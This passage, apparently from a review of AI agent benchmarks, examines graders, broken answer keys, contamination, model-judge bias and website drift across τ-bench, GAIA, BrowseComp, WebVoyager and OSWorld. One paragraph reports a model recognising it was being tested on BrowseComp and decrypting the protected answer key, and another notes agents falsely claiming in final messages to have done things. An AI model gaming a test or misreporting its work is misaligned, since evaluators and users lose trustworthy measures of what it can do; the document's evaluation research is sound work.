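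Froger and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs. The verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and a model judge working alone agreed 72% of the time. Only 53% of the runs the judge accepted had succeeded, compared with 99% for the verifier. Based on these figures and the share of successes each one found, the judge accepted roughly a third of failed runs, and the verifier accepted under 1%. The improvement is large, but the labels cover only this one simulated phone, where the designers had marked every tool in advance as reading or writing.

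The rule about the number of changes can penalize agents that correct their own mistakes. An agent that books the wrong flight and then fixes the booking has made more changes than the answer key contains, so under this rule it should fail even though the final state is right. Whether that's unfair depends on the setting. A real airline might charge for both changes, and the passenger would care about the mistake even though the agent fixed it.

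There is some evidence that changes to the environment deserve this attention. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in runs on τ-bench, each additional deviation in a step that changes the environment reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the shop tasks. Part of this effect is built into the benchmark, since a grader that compares databases will fail runs that write the wrong data.

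### τ-bench and its leaderboards in 2026

Better graders don't help if the list of correct actions is wrong. According to Princeton University's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions in the policy. The best accuracy on the page is 58.8%, but because of these faults, the remaining 41 points are not a reliable measure of room for improvement. The main results now come from *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a subset of 26 tasks. Some of the excluded tasks had dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

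Liu's November 2026 audit instead examines what happens when a leaderboard applies the rules. As the first section described, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded ungraded τ-bench runs as failures, which put a general-purpose scaffold 13 points behind a specialised one. The missing grades affected some models more than others. With the general-purpose scaffold, OpenAI's o3 rose from its published score of 20% to 38% once Liu had graded every run, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 52% to 60%. Grading every run reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons between the archived runs of the two scaffolds.

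The scaffolds tied overall, but their results also varied by model. After the correction, the general-purpose scaffold still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by less than before, and its lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet offset much of that deficit. With 40 to 82 runs per model, the small gaps could easily be chance.

Another fault arose because τ-bench's grader builds the goal state by carrying out the correct actions, and the software added these to the same list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone who used such records to test model judges or train agents would have been working partly with the grader's behaviour.

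Regrading old runs can introduce new errors. Version 1.0.0 of τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking. In the telecom tasks, where the customer's side also has tools, the regrading command misread four files and rebuilt the environment without those tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual calls but still finished and reported a score.

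The response has been good, but the leaderboard's archived scores had not changed by early November. The maintainers confirmed the three faults Liu reported and posted notices within five weeks, and they now describe the general-purpose scaffold's airline scores as a lower bound. τ²-bench now lists results from version 2.0.0 separately from earlier ones, with a warning not to compare them. Liu recommends that leaderboards print the share of runs that reached the grader. This would take almost no effort, and readers would have noticed the problem at once if they had seen "51% graded" beside a score of 30%.

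### Wrong keys in frozen code

Answer keys can be wrong even when the environment doesn't change. The largest recent audit comes from coding, where agents work on stored copies of software. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding faults in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and it withdrew that recommendation.

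An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks (27% of the whole set) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they marked 249 (34%) as broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share could be higher.

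Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and others were so weak that an incomplete solution passed. In some tasks the instructions left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which draws on an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

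Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If they couldn't, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but frontier models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes. In others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution from its training data. High scores on this benchmark are therefore as hard to interpret as low ones.

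The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to copied websites. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tests from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution. τ-bench uses answer keys written for the benchmark, but 24 of its 50 airline tasks have known faults. Drift can't be the main cause of the faults in either benchmark.

### Repeatability against realism

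The best argument for a closed copy is that an evaluator can run the same task many times. On a live site, the evaluator couldn't tell whether differences between runs came from the agent or from the site. Microsoft ran twelve models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in its benchmark. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65% of runs. It solved 91% of the tasks at least once but only 25% all 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each succeeded in about 38% of runs, but Opus solved 14% of the tasks all 20 times and Kimi solved 3%.

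Copies also let evaluators create situations they could not arrange on somebody else's site. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, imitates eleven well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Uber, and has settings that introduce slow responses and errors. The prices, dates and stock on each site are fixed, the agent starts logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs.

Those conveniences also remove some of what makes the real web difficult. *WAREX*, a project published by Microsoft, added unstable connections, server faults and unexpected pop-ups to WebArena, REAL and a third benchmark, and success rates dropped significantly. A score on a clean copy therefore probably overestimates how well an agent would do on the live site, even when the grader is perfect. Copies can still be hard. On *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, the best agent succeeded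 37% of the time.

How much realism a copy needs depends on what the agent will do in it. Pysklo and colleagues state the requirement precisely. Let *f* be the real service, which takes a request *r* and a current state *S* and returns a new state and a response, and let *f̂* be the copy. The copy is good enough if

$$f(r, S) = \hat{f}(r, S) \quad \text{for every } r \in R^{*} \text{ and every } S$$

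where *R*\* is the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use. They test their copies against the real services. But the builders have to choose *R*\* before they have seen every agent, and a later agent may find an unusual solution that relies on a request outside it. The copy could then reject a method that works on the real service. They also leave out effects that the agent can't observe, such as notifications. This makes no difference to the grading, but in a real company an agent that sends 500 people an unwanted notification has done some harm.

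Change over time is easier to restore in a closed copy. In Gaia2, the clock runs while the agent thinks, and messages arrive on a schedule. In one scenario, the agent must ask colleagues who will order the taxi, and order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The answer key stays correct because its author also wrote the schedule. Such a test can show whether an agent copes with changes the author planned, but it can't include changes the benchmark's creators didn't expect, such as a redesigned page or a withdrawn flight.

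## GAIA and BrowseComp: fixed answers to be found on the open web

Agents on the live web encounter unplanned changes, which can also make an answer key wrong. GAIA and BrowseComp limit this risk by asking only for short facts that should stay the same. Pages may move and search results may shift from day to day, but the correct answer is still a single name or number that is easy to compare with the agent's reply.

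### How GAIA's questions came about

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious. One is how many people enrolled in a particular 2018 clinical trial, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Others require combining several sources or come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or a photo.

The researchers wrote the first questions themselves and gave them to paid annotators as examples, along with a list of rules. Each question had to rest on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia. The answer had to be unambiguous, stay the same over time, and consist of a number or a few words. It also could not appear online in plain text, so that a single search would not reveal it.

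Suppose an annotator wants to ask about a small transport museum. The rules exclude the question "How many visitors did the museum have last year?" because the answer changes every January. The annotator could instead ask, "According to the museum's 2019 annual report, how many more visitors did it have in 2018 than in 2017?" The report gives both totals and the agent has to subtract one from the other, so the answer, 4310, is not on any page. Naming the report also makes clear which figures to use if the museum later revises them.

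Two new annotators then answered each question independently. A question was valid if both agreed with its author, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Of 623 new questions, 68% were valid as written, but only 47% of the hardest ones were. The team repaired or removed the rest, many of which were ambiguous in ways their authors had missed, such as citing a web page without a date. Writing and checking a question took about two hours of annotators' time.

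The same annotators supplied GAIA's human score of 92%, which is probably a little too high because it counts only their answers to valid questions, and a question that both of them got wrong was not valid. The score therefore could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% means that one of the two annotators made a mistake on about 16% of the valid questions.

### BrowseComp starts from the answer

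BrowseComp, published in 2025, has 1,266 questions that are hard for people too. Its first author, Jason Wei, also described the asymmetry of verification, which the benchmark relies on. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof explain the method in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The question writer picked a person, place or thing and asked for it by listing several properties that together identify it. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the writer then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the leading models of the time failed. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

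A BrowseComp writer who started from the transport museum might ask, "Which museum opened in the 1970s in a former railway station, had a former professional footballer as its first director, and closed for a few months after a fire in the following decade?" Anyone who has the museum's name can check it against the museum's history page, the director's biography and a newspaper report of the fire. Without the name, a searcher has nothing distinctive to type into a search engine and may have to go through hundreds of museums in old stations, looking up each one's first director.

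### Scores in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA with add-on tools that the researchers chose by hand for each question. It answered 30% of the easiest questions and none of the hardest. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the best of 15 agents is now 79.2% accurate. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.0% for Gemini 3 Flash in a single attempt on the questions that need neither a file nor an image. With four attempts and a rule for choosing among them, the model reached 94% to 97%. The percentages imply that this subset has only 64 questions, so each is worth about 1.6 points. Even so, the best agents now score too high on GAIA's search questions for the benchmark to distinguish them well.

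Scores on BrowseComp have also risen. According to Allabadi and colleagues, most of the systems in the original paper scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50% with specialised methods and a lot of computing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports scores between 51.4% and 77.3% for eleven models using the same scaffold. Anthropic reports 83.73% for Claude Opus 4.6 working as a single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent version. In the *LiveBrowseComp* study, people limited to web search, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30%.

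Short answers make grading reliable. Zhao and colleagues used a model judge to compare answers with the key, reviewed 200 of its verdicts by hand, and disagreed with one. The judges of whole agent runs in AgentRewardBench were far less reliable. The main problems with GAIA and BrowseComp come from the questions and the web rather than the grading.

### When more than one answer fits

A writer who starts from the answer knows that it meets every condition, but it is much harder to know that nothing else does. Let *N* be the number of other candidates, and let *f*₁ to *f*ₖ be the shares of candidates that meet each of the *k* conditions. If the conditions are independent, the expected number of other correct answers is

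$$E = N f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k$$

Suppose that 20,000 other museums opened in the 1970s, one in 100 is in a former station, one in 100 had a footballer as its first director, and one in 20 had such a fire. Then *E* is 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.1, so there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that a second museum fits. Adding a condition that only a tenth of museums meet would reduce this to about one in a hundred, but the writer could also get that extra fact wrong.

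Both kinds of error occur. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) checked BrowseComp's questions against documents and removed 13 whose answers were ambiguous or not unique. They also found a question about an author who had returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. Zhao and colleagues then examined 200 of the remaining questions and confirmed errors in ten. One asked for a player's previous team, but the player had been on several and the answer key listed only one. Another confused two people with the same name.

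That is an error rate of 5% in a set that people had already cleaned. The true rate may be higher, because Zhao and colleagues reviewed only the questions their software had flagged. When an agent scores above 80% on the original BrowseComp, errors in the answer key may therefore account for a good part of its apparent failures.

### When the source changes

If the transport museum takes its 2019 report offline, 4310 is still correct but no agent can find it. If it replaces the report with a corrected version, a careful agent may give a different number and be marked wrong. Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay this way, so they chose sources that seemed likely to last, specified dates where they could, and suggested replacing broken questions every year.

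The number of BrowseComp questions that have become unanswerable is hard to estimate. When Chen and colleagues tried to collect documents for all 1,266 questions a few months after the benchmark appeared, they obtained complete evidence for 830. Missing pages explain only part of the loss. OpenAI's o3 model, which they used to find the evidence, returned nothing usable for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because at least one page would not download, but o3 had made up some of those addresses. They also removed 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps. At most a third of the questions had become unanswerable, and the real share was probably much smaller.

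The search engine affects scores more. Allabadi and colleagues noticed that the same query returned pages in a different order each time, so their agent sent every query several times and kept the most frequent results. Chen and colleagues had agents search a fixed set of documents with two different tools. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. Changing the tool also reversed some rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with the keyword search but trailed it by 7.5 points with the other. Commercial search engines change without notice, so BrowseComp scores from different months may differ for reasons unrelated to the agents.

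### When the agent meets the answers

Once a benchmark is public, its questions appear in other documents. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), a paper on statistical methods, lists 27 GAIA questions in an appendix. An agent that searches for a distinctive phrase from its question may find pages like this, some of which include the answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of exposure: the agent's search results point to the benchmark's own files or to sites that collect exam questions, a page it opens contains the question, or the page contains both the question and the answer. They tested agents on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, whose exam questions many websites have copied, the main agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions.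 It answered 97.5% of those correctly, compared with 87.3% across the whole set.

Their headline result, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, is weaker. It comes from 149 medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of contamination (20.8%), but those 77 may be harder than the rest. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, and finding them could have added at most two points to its score. On two of the other sets, the agent did better on the uncontaminated questions. Exam questions are also copied far more widely than BrowseComp's, so none of these rates should be applied to BrowseComp.

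The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, describes how the model recognised that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the protected answers. The entry's summary is AI-generated, but Anthropic has corrected the model's published scores because of unintended solutions. Protections designed to keep agents from finding leaked answers by accident may not stop one that deliberately looks for the answer key.

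Models can also answer some questions without searching. In the *LiveBrowseComp* study, MiniMax M2.5 without tools answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The questions need not have been in its training data, since a model trained on much of the web may already be able to name the museum and its first director. This is a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without being able to search.

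The researchers also let six models search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. On average, the models solved 6.2% of questions at least once in four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. The researchers conclude that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess. They may be right, but an agent that withholds an answer when it finds no support would also score badly on this test, even though most users would be better served by that behaviour.

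### Hiding answers, blocking pages and freezing the web

GAIA publishes all its questions but withholds the answers to 300 of them. This keeps the official key off the web, although anyone can still solve a question and post the result. Withholding answers also makes errors harder to find. Zhao and colleagues could audit BrowseComp-Plus only because they had its answers.

Evaluators can also block pages known to contain answers. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and later improved its method for detecting unintended solutions. In the single-agent test, the new method found three that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, it flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These corrections are small,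 but they cover only the leaks that Anthropic detected. Wang and colleagues' detector, which reads the pages and not just their addresses, missed about one in six leaked answers on the set where people had checked it fully.

BrowseComp-Plus has agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead of the live web. The collection includes the pages that support each answer and many that look relevant but don't help. Chen and colleagues kept the 830 BrowseComp questions with complete evidence, and fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that evidence. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions using the better search tool and 93.5% when it received all the supporting pages at once, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the pages. People confirmed that the questions it missed with all the pages were answerable too.

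A fixed collection, like copied websites, makes the test repeatable but less realistic. The collection is tiny compared with the web, although that may matter less than it seems. Chen and colleagues added almost 9.7 million documents and tested two weaker models, whose scores with the better search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1% for one and 8.3% for the other. *CORE* (2026) uses a version with BrowseComp-Plus questions and a much larger collection of 553 million web documents. Models can still answer from memory with a fixed collection.

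### Fresh questions

The remedy for memory is to keep writing new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark's construction. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, they did much worse than on BrowseComp, while people did about equally well on both (scores in percent):

| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
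| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 |
| People | 30 | 31 |

The human scores suggest that the new questions aren't harder to research, so the models' scores probably dropped because they could rely less on memory. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the eleven models on BrowseComp but beat five of them on the new questions. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered the most BrowseComp questions without searching, came last on the new ones. The advantage of fresh questions is temporary, because *LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May 2026 and a model trained on more recent data may already be able to answer some of its questions without searching.

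Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAgentBench*, try to make renewing a benchmark routine. They collect requests that real users have posted on forums, social media and video sites, and remove those that a simple search can answer. Annotators then rewrite open-ended requests so that each has one short, stable answer. Two people answer every task without seeing a reference answer. If they disagree, a third decides whether the task is ambiguous and gives the final answer. This double-blind labelling catches many ambiguities, but not mistakes that both people make.

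The first release has 374 tasks, most of them in Chinese. People solved 69% and the best agent, Manus, solved 35%. The agents date from 2025, so the gap is out of date. Some of it also came from missing features. Gemini Deep Research did not accept images, audio or video at the time and scored zero on tasks that needed them. The human score is much lower than GAIA's 92%, which could mean that the tasks are harder or that the answer key has more errors. The paper gives results for only one release, so it does not show how well the renewal works. Comparing old agents with new ones will also require new runs on each release.

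Questions whose answers are supposed to change need a different kind of key, which a later section describes.

### Reading without acting

GAIA requires no action on websites beyond clicking. Mialon and colleagues left out uploading files, posting comments and booking meetings to avoid spamming real sites. Gaia2 later tested such actions on a simulated phone. BrowseComp's questions also require only reading. Because agents change nothing on the sites, evaluators have nothing to inspect or reset and can run both tests on the live web with little preparation.

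It also means the scores measure search and reasoning but not action. An agent that gets 87% on BrowseComp can probably find the transport museum, but the score is not evidence that it could book exactly one ticket there.

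## WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web: tasks on live websites

The answers to many everyday requests, such as finding the cheapest hotel in Bali next month, change over time, so WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web mostly don't use stored answers. Instead, people or model judges look at each run and decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

### WebVoyager

For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking.com, GitHub and Google Flights. They adapted some from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark of stored web pages, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more, and checked by hand that the sites contained the answers. In one task, the agent has to find the place nearest a given postcode where a customer can pick up a particular iPad cover.

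WebVoyager provides an answer for every task but labels only 22.3% of the answers "golden", meaning that they list every correct reply and are expected to stay correct for a while. The rest, labelled "possible", are examples of correct replies to tasks that are open-ended, have too many right answers to list, or depend on live information such as ticket prices. A different reply may be just as good, so failing to match a "possible" answer doesn't show that an agent is wrong.

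People therefore judged the runs from the screenshots and actions. He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, as a judge. On 300 tasks, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it saw them all. They then ran their agent with three different language models and had each model judge all the runs (success rates in percent):

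| Judge | Agent using GPT-4V | Agent using Claude 3 Opus | Agent using GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 55.4 | 64.1 |

Every judge gave its highest score to the agent that used the same model as the judge. Two of these leads are under two points and could be chance. But Claude 3 Opus scored the Claude agent 6.5 points above the GPT-4V agent, while GPT-4V scored it 4.3 points below.

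### Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge

WebVoyager's tasks were also too easy. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer without using the site any further. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. This is a failure of task validity, since an agent could pass half the test without being able to operate a website.

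Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web as a harder test. They first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded solutions, though some tasks with outdated solutions may still have been possible by another route. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote another 24, took 34 from a later live version and wrote 75 new ones, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 sites. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of the tasks.

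Online-Mind2Web's tasks don't need stored answers. The benchmark's model judge, WebJudge, works out the criteria from the task description. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest hotel in Bali with free Wi-Fi from 20 to 24 May. WebJudge grades a run in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the requirements it states, which are Bali, the dates, free Wi-Fi and the lowest price. It must not add any of its own. For words like "cheapest", its instructions say that the agent has to use the site's sorting function.
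2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher, so a run with 100 screenshots might be reduced to the few that show the dates, the Wi-Fi filter and the sorted list.
3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and gives a verdict of success or failure.

The grading rules are strict about filters. If the user wants items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails, even though every result meets the request. But if the agent sets everything correctly and the site finds no matches, the run passes. This second rule keeps a task valid when hotels change or sell out, but it doesn't help if the site removes a filter the task requires.

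WebJudge ignores the agent's final message, because some agents don't provide one and others claim things that never happened. This avoids many false passes, but an agent that finds the right hotel and then tells the user the wrong price can still pass. Such errors may be common. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that required finding a page and extracting information from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 43% of the tasks when it only had to find the page, but on 21% when it also had to report the information correctly.

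### How often WebJudge agrees with people

Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every run by six agents, with a third person settling disagreements. WebJudge agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. WebVoyager's judging method managed 73.9% and 78.7% with the same two models, largely because it believed false claims in the agents' final messages. The success rates (in percent) were:

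| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 59.7 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 39.8 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 40.1 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 35.8 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 34.7 |

Operator led Claude Computer Use 3.7 by 5 points when people judged the runs, but by 11 or 12 when WebJudge did. The published agreement rates imply that WebJudge's errors favored Operator. With o4-mini, WebJudge accepted about 17% of Operator's failed runs and rejected 16% of its successful ones, compared with 10% and 24% for Claude Computer Use 3.7. WebJudge can therefore distinguish an agent that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time, but it isn't reliable enough to rank agents a few points apart.

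WebJudge's agreement with people also depends on the tasks. On WebRetriever's larger set, which covers 800 sites, WebJudge agreed with people 71% of the time with GPT-4o, 75% with o4-mini and 81% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. WebRetriever's own judge also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and agreed 91% of the time. It reads the requests the browser sent to the site as well as the final screenshot. A request for hotels contains the exact dates and filters, which a screenshot might not show. The WebRetriever team designed the judge and the tasks together, which may have helped, but the judge also agreed with people 97% of the time on Online-Mind2Web runs by three agents.

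### Why scores on the same benchmark differ

Many companies have published WebVoyager scores, but they haven't all run the same test. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, compared the methods behind these scores, including the following:

| System | Published score | Tasks used | Who judged the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 643 | One person per task |
| Convergence | 82% | 640 | A model, then people checked every run |
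| Project Mariner | 83.5% | Unknown number removed | Three people per task |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8% | 635 | A model |
| Operator | 87% | Unknown number removed | Unknown |
| Browser Use | 89% | 588 | A model, then people checked the runs it had not passed |

Dropping tasks can change an agent's score substantially. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many were only difficult. A score of 89% on the remaining 588 tasks means about 523 successes. If the agent had failed all 55 removed tasks, its score on the full set of 643 would have been 81%.

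More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, which evaluators now have to move. Agent-E's developers added eight months, but many others don't explain what they did. How far the dates move affects the difficulty, because on some booking calendars the agent has to click through one month at a time. Skyvern's developers also made some tasks easier, for example by requiring a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

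The judging methods differ just as much. Some developers gave a model judge only the last screenshot, while others gave it five or fifteen. Browser Use's method is the least fair to its competitors. Its developers had people review the runs that the judge had marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it had passed. The review could therefore only raise the score, because it corrected false failures without checking for false passes.

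Sites such as Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary also sometimes block automated visitors or show them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep them out. The Agent-E paper counts these runs as failures, but most other papers don't say how they handled them, and there was no common rule on when an agent could try again. Pages also vary with the agent's location. ESPN's home page shows different sports in different countries, and sites in the European Union have to show cookie banners. Agent-E was tested from India, and most other papers don't give a location.

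These problems continue in newer work. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also removed 55 WebVoyager tasks and moved dates in others. They had to run the 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks separately because their usual browser settings triggered the site's defences. They acknowledge that scores drift as sites change, so they tested all their own models during the same period. This sensible precaution doesn't make their scores comparable with those from earlier tests.

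### A standard protocol

Emergence WebVoyager, published in March 2026, replaces these choices with common rules. It has 535 tasks, and each one names the site the agent must use. A script sets the dates in tasks relative to the start of the test, so a hotel search might always be for a stay that starts 20 days later. Akkil and colleagues also rewrote tasks that depended on the time of day, so a search for locksmiths that were "open now" became a search for ones open at 10 a.m.

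A person may solve a CAPTCHA on a site the agent needs for its task. The agent may retry after an outage or a block, but not after its own mistake or a bug in its software. The researchers recommend running all tests from a US internet address. People judge the runs against written criteria for each task because the researchers don't yet consider model judges reliable enough.

The annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. If they made independent mistakes at equal rates, each was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with nearly 6% for the AgentRewardBench labels. The clearer criteria probably explain much of the difference, although the two benchmarks used different tasks and agents.

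Under these rules, Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had published for WebVoyager. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. The 18-point gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI overstated Operator's ability, because Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any run that finished on the wrong site, while OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks. Separating these effects would require running the original tasks under the new rules.

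### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. When Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web that year, four succeeded only about 30% of the time. The newer Browser Use did no better than SeeAct, which dated from early 2024. Xue and colleagues concluded that the earlier results had been too optimistic.

The high scores did give a misleading picture of agents' abilities. But Browser Use's drop from 89% to 30% reflects both harder tasks and stricter judging, and the test conditions also differed between agents. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps. Claude Computer Use 3.7 had 50 steps, and Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots.

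These results are now out of date. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that scores 86.4% on WebVoyager and 66.4% on Online-Mind2Web. A larger version scores 87.6% and 68.1%. Both may still trail Operator on Online-Mind2Web. Liu and colleagues graded their models using WebJudge with GPT-4o, and Operator had scored 71.8% when graded the same way. Operator's lower score of 61.3% came from human graders, so it isn't directly comparable with theirs.

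The highest score is much higher, at 97.0% for Browser Use Cloud in Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a ranking last updated in April 2026. This score can't be directly compared with the older ones either. Steel.dev warns that people, WebJudge and custom judges can score the same agent differently. OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark's own leaderboard, asks developers to use o4-mini for automatic judging. With that model, WebJudge rejected 16% to 31% of the successful runs in Xue and colleagues' tests, depending on the agent. At those rates, even a perfect agent would score no more than 84%, so the 97% probably came from a different judge.

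The scaffold also affects scores. In one result that Liu and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 67.7% on 291 of the tasks. The same model scores 36.7% with the SeeAct scaffold on Princeton University's leaderboard page *SeeAct*. Princeton has stopped adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* ranking, so readers can no longer use it to compare the latest models under a common setup.

### Broken tasks in OSWorld

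The clearest measurement of the effect of drift comes from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a virtual desktop computer. Some of its tasks use real websites in Chrome, and the grader is often a program that looks for a particular element in the page's code, such as a price or a menu with a certain name. If the site's developers rename the element, the program can't find it and fails the agent, even if the agent completed the task correctly.

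Changes to websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the measured success rate of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the drop could be that large only if UI-TARS would have passed every broken task had it still worked. If UI-TARS would have failed some of them anyway, the true effect was smaller. The effect on its overall OSWorld score was also smaller, because Chrome tasks are only one part of the benchmark.

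A judge that uses screenshots would probably have avoided many of these errors, since renaming an element doesn't change how the page looks. Evaluators on live sites therefore have to choose between a program that is accurate until the site changes and a judge that handles changes better but makes more mistakes from the start.

XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, found many problems with its website tasks. Apple had changed the addresses of its comparison pages, Budget.com had introduced a CAPTCHA, and NBA.com blocked visitors from some places. Speedtest.net had removed the option to export results as a file, so the lab changed the task. In July 2025 it released OSWorld-Verified, which fixes the problems users had reported. On its project page, *OSWorld*, the lab asks developers to compare new results only with the updated results.

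Repairs like these last only until the sites change again, and they make old and new scores harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have errors that make them invalid. It also warns that differences between published scores may come from changes to the benchmark. XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 as a separate benchmark, not another repair. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, it has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

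### Recreating old versions of websites

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) argues that live sites are unsuitable for studying how agents cope with change, because the sites change slowly and unpredictably and researchers can't control what changes. If an agent's score falls after a redesign, the cause might be the new layout, different content or a block on automated visitors, and researchers can't bring back the old site to check.

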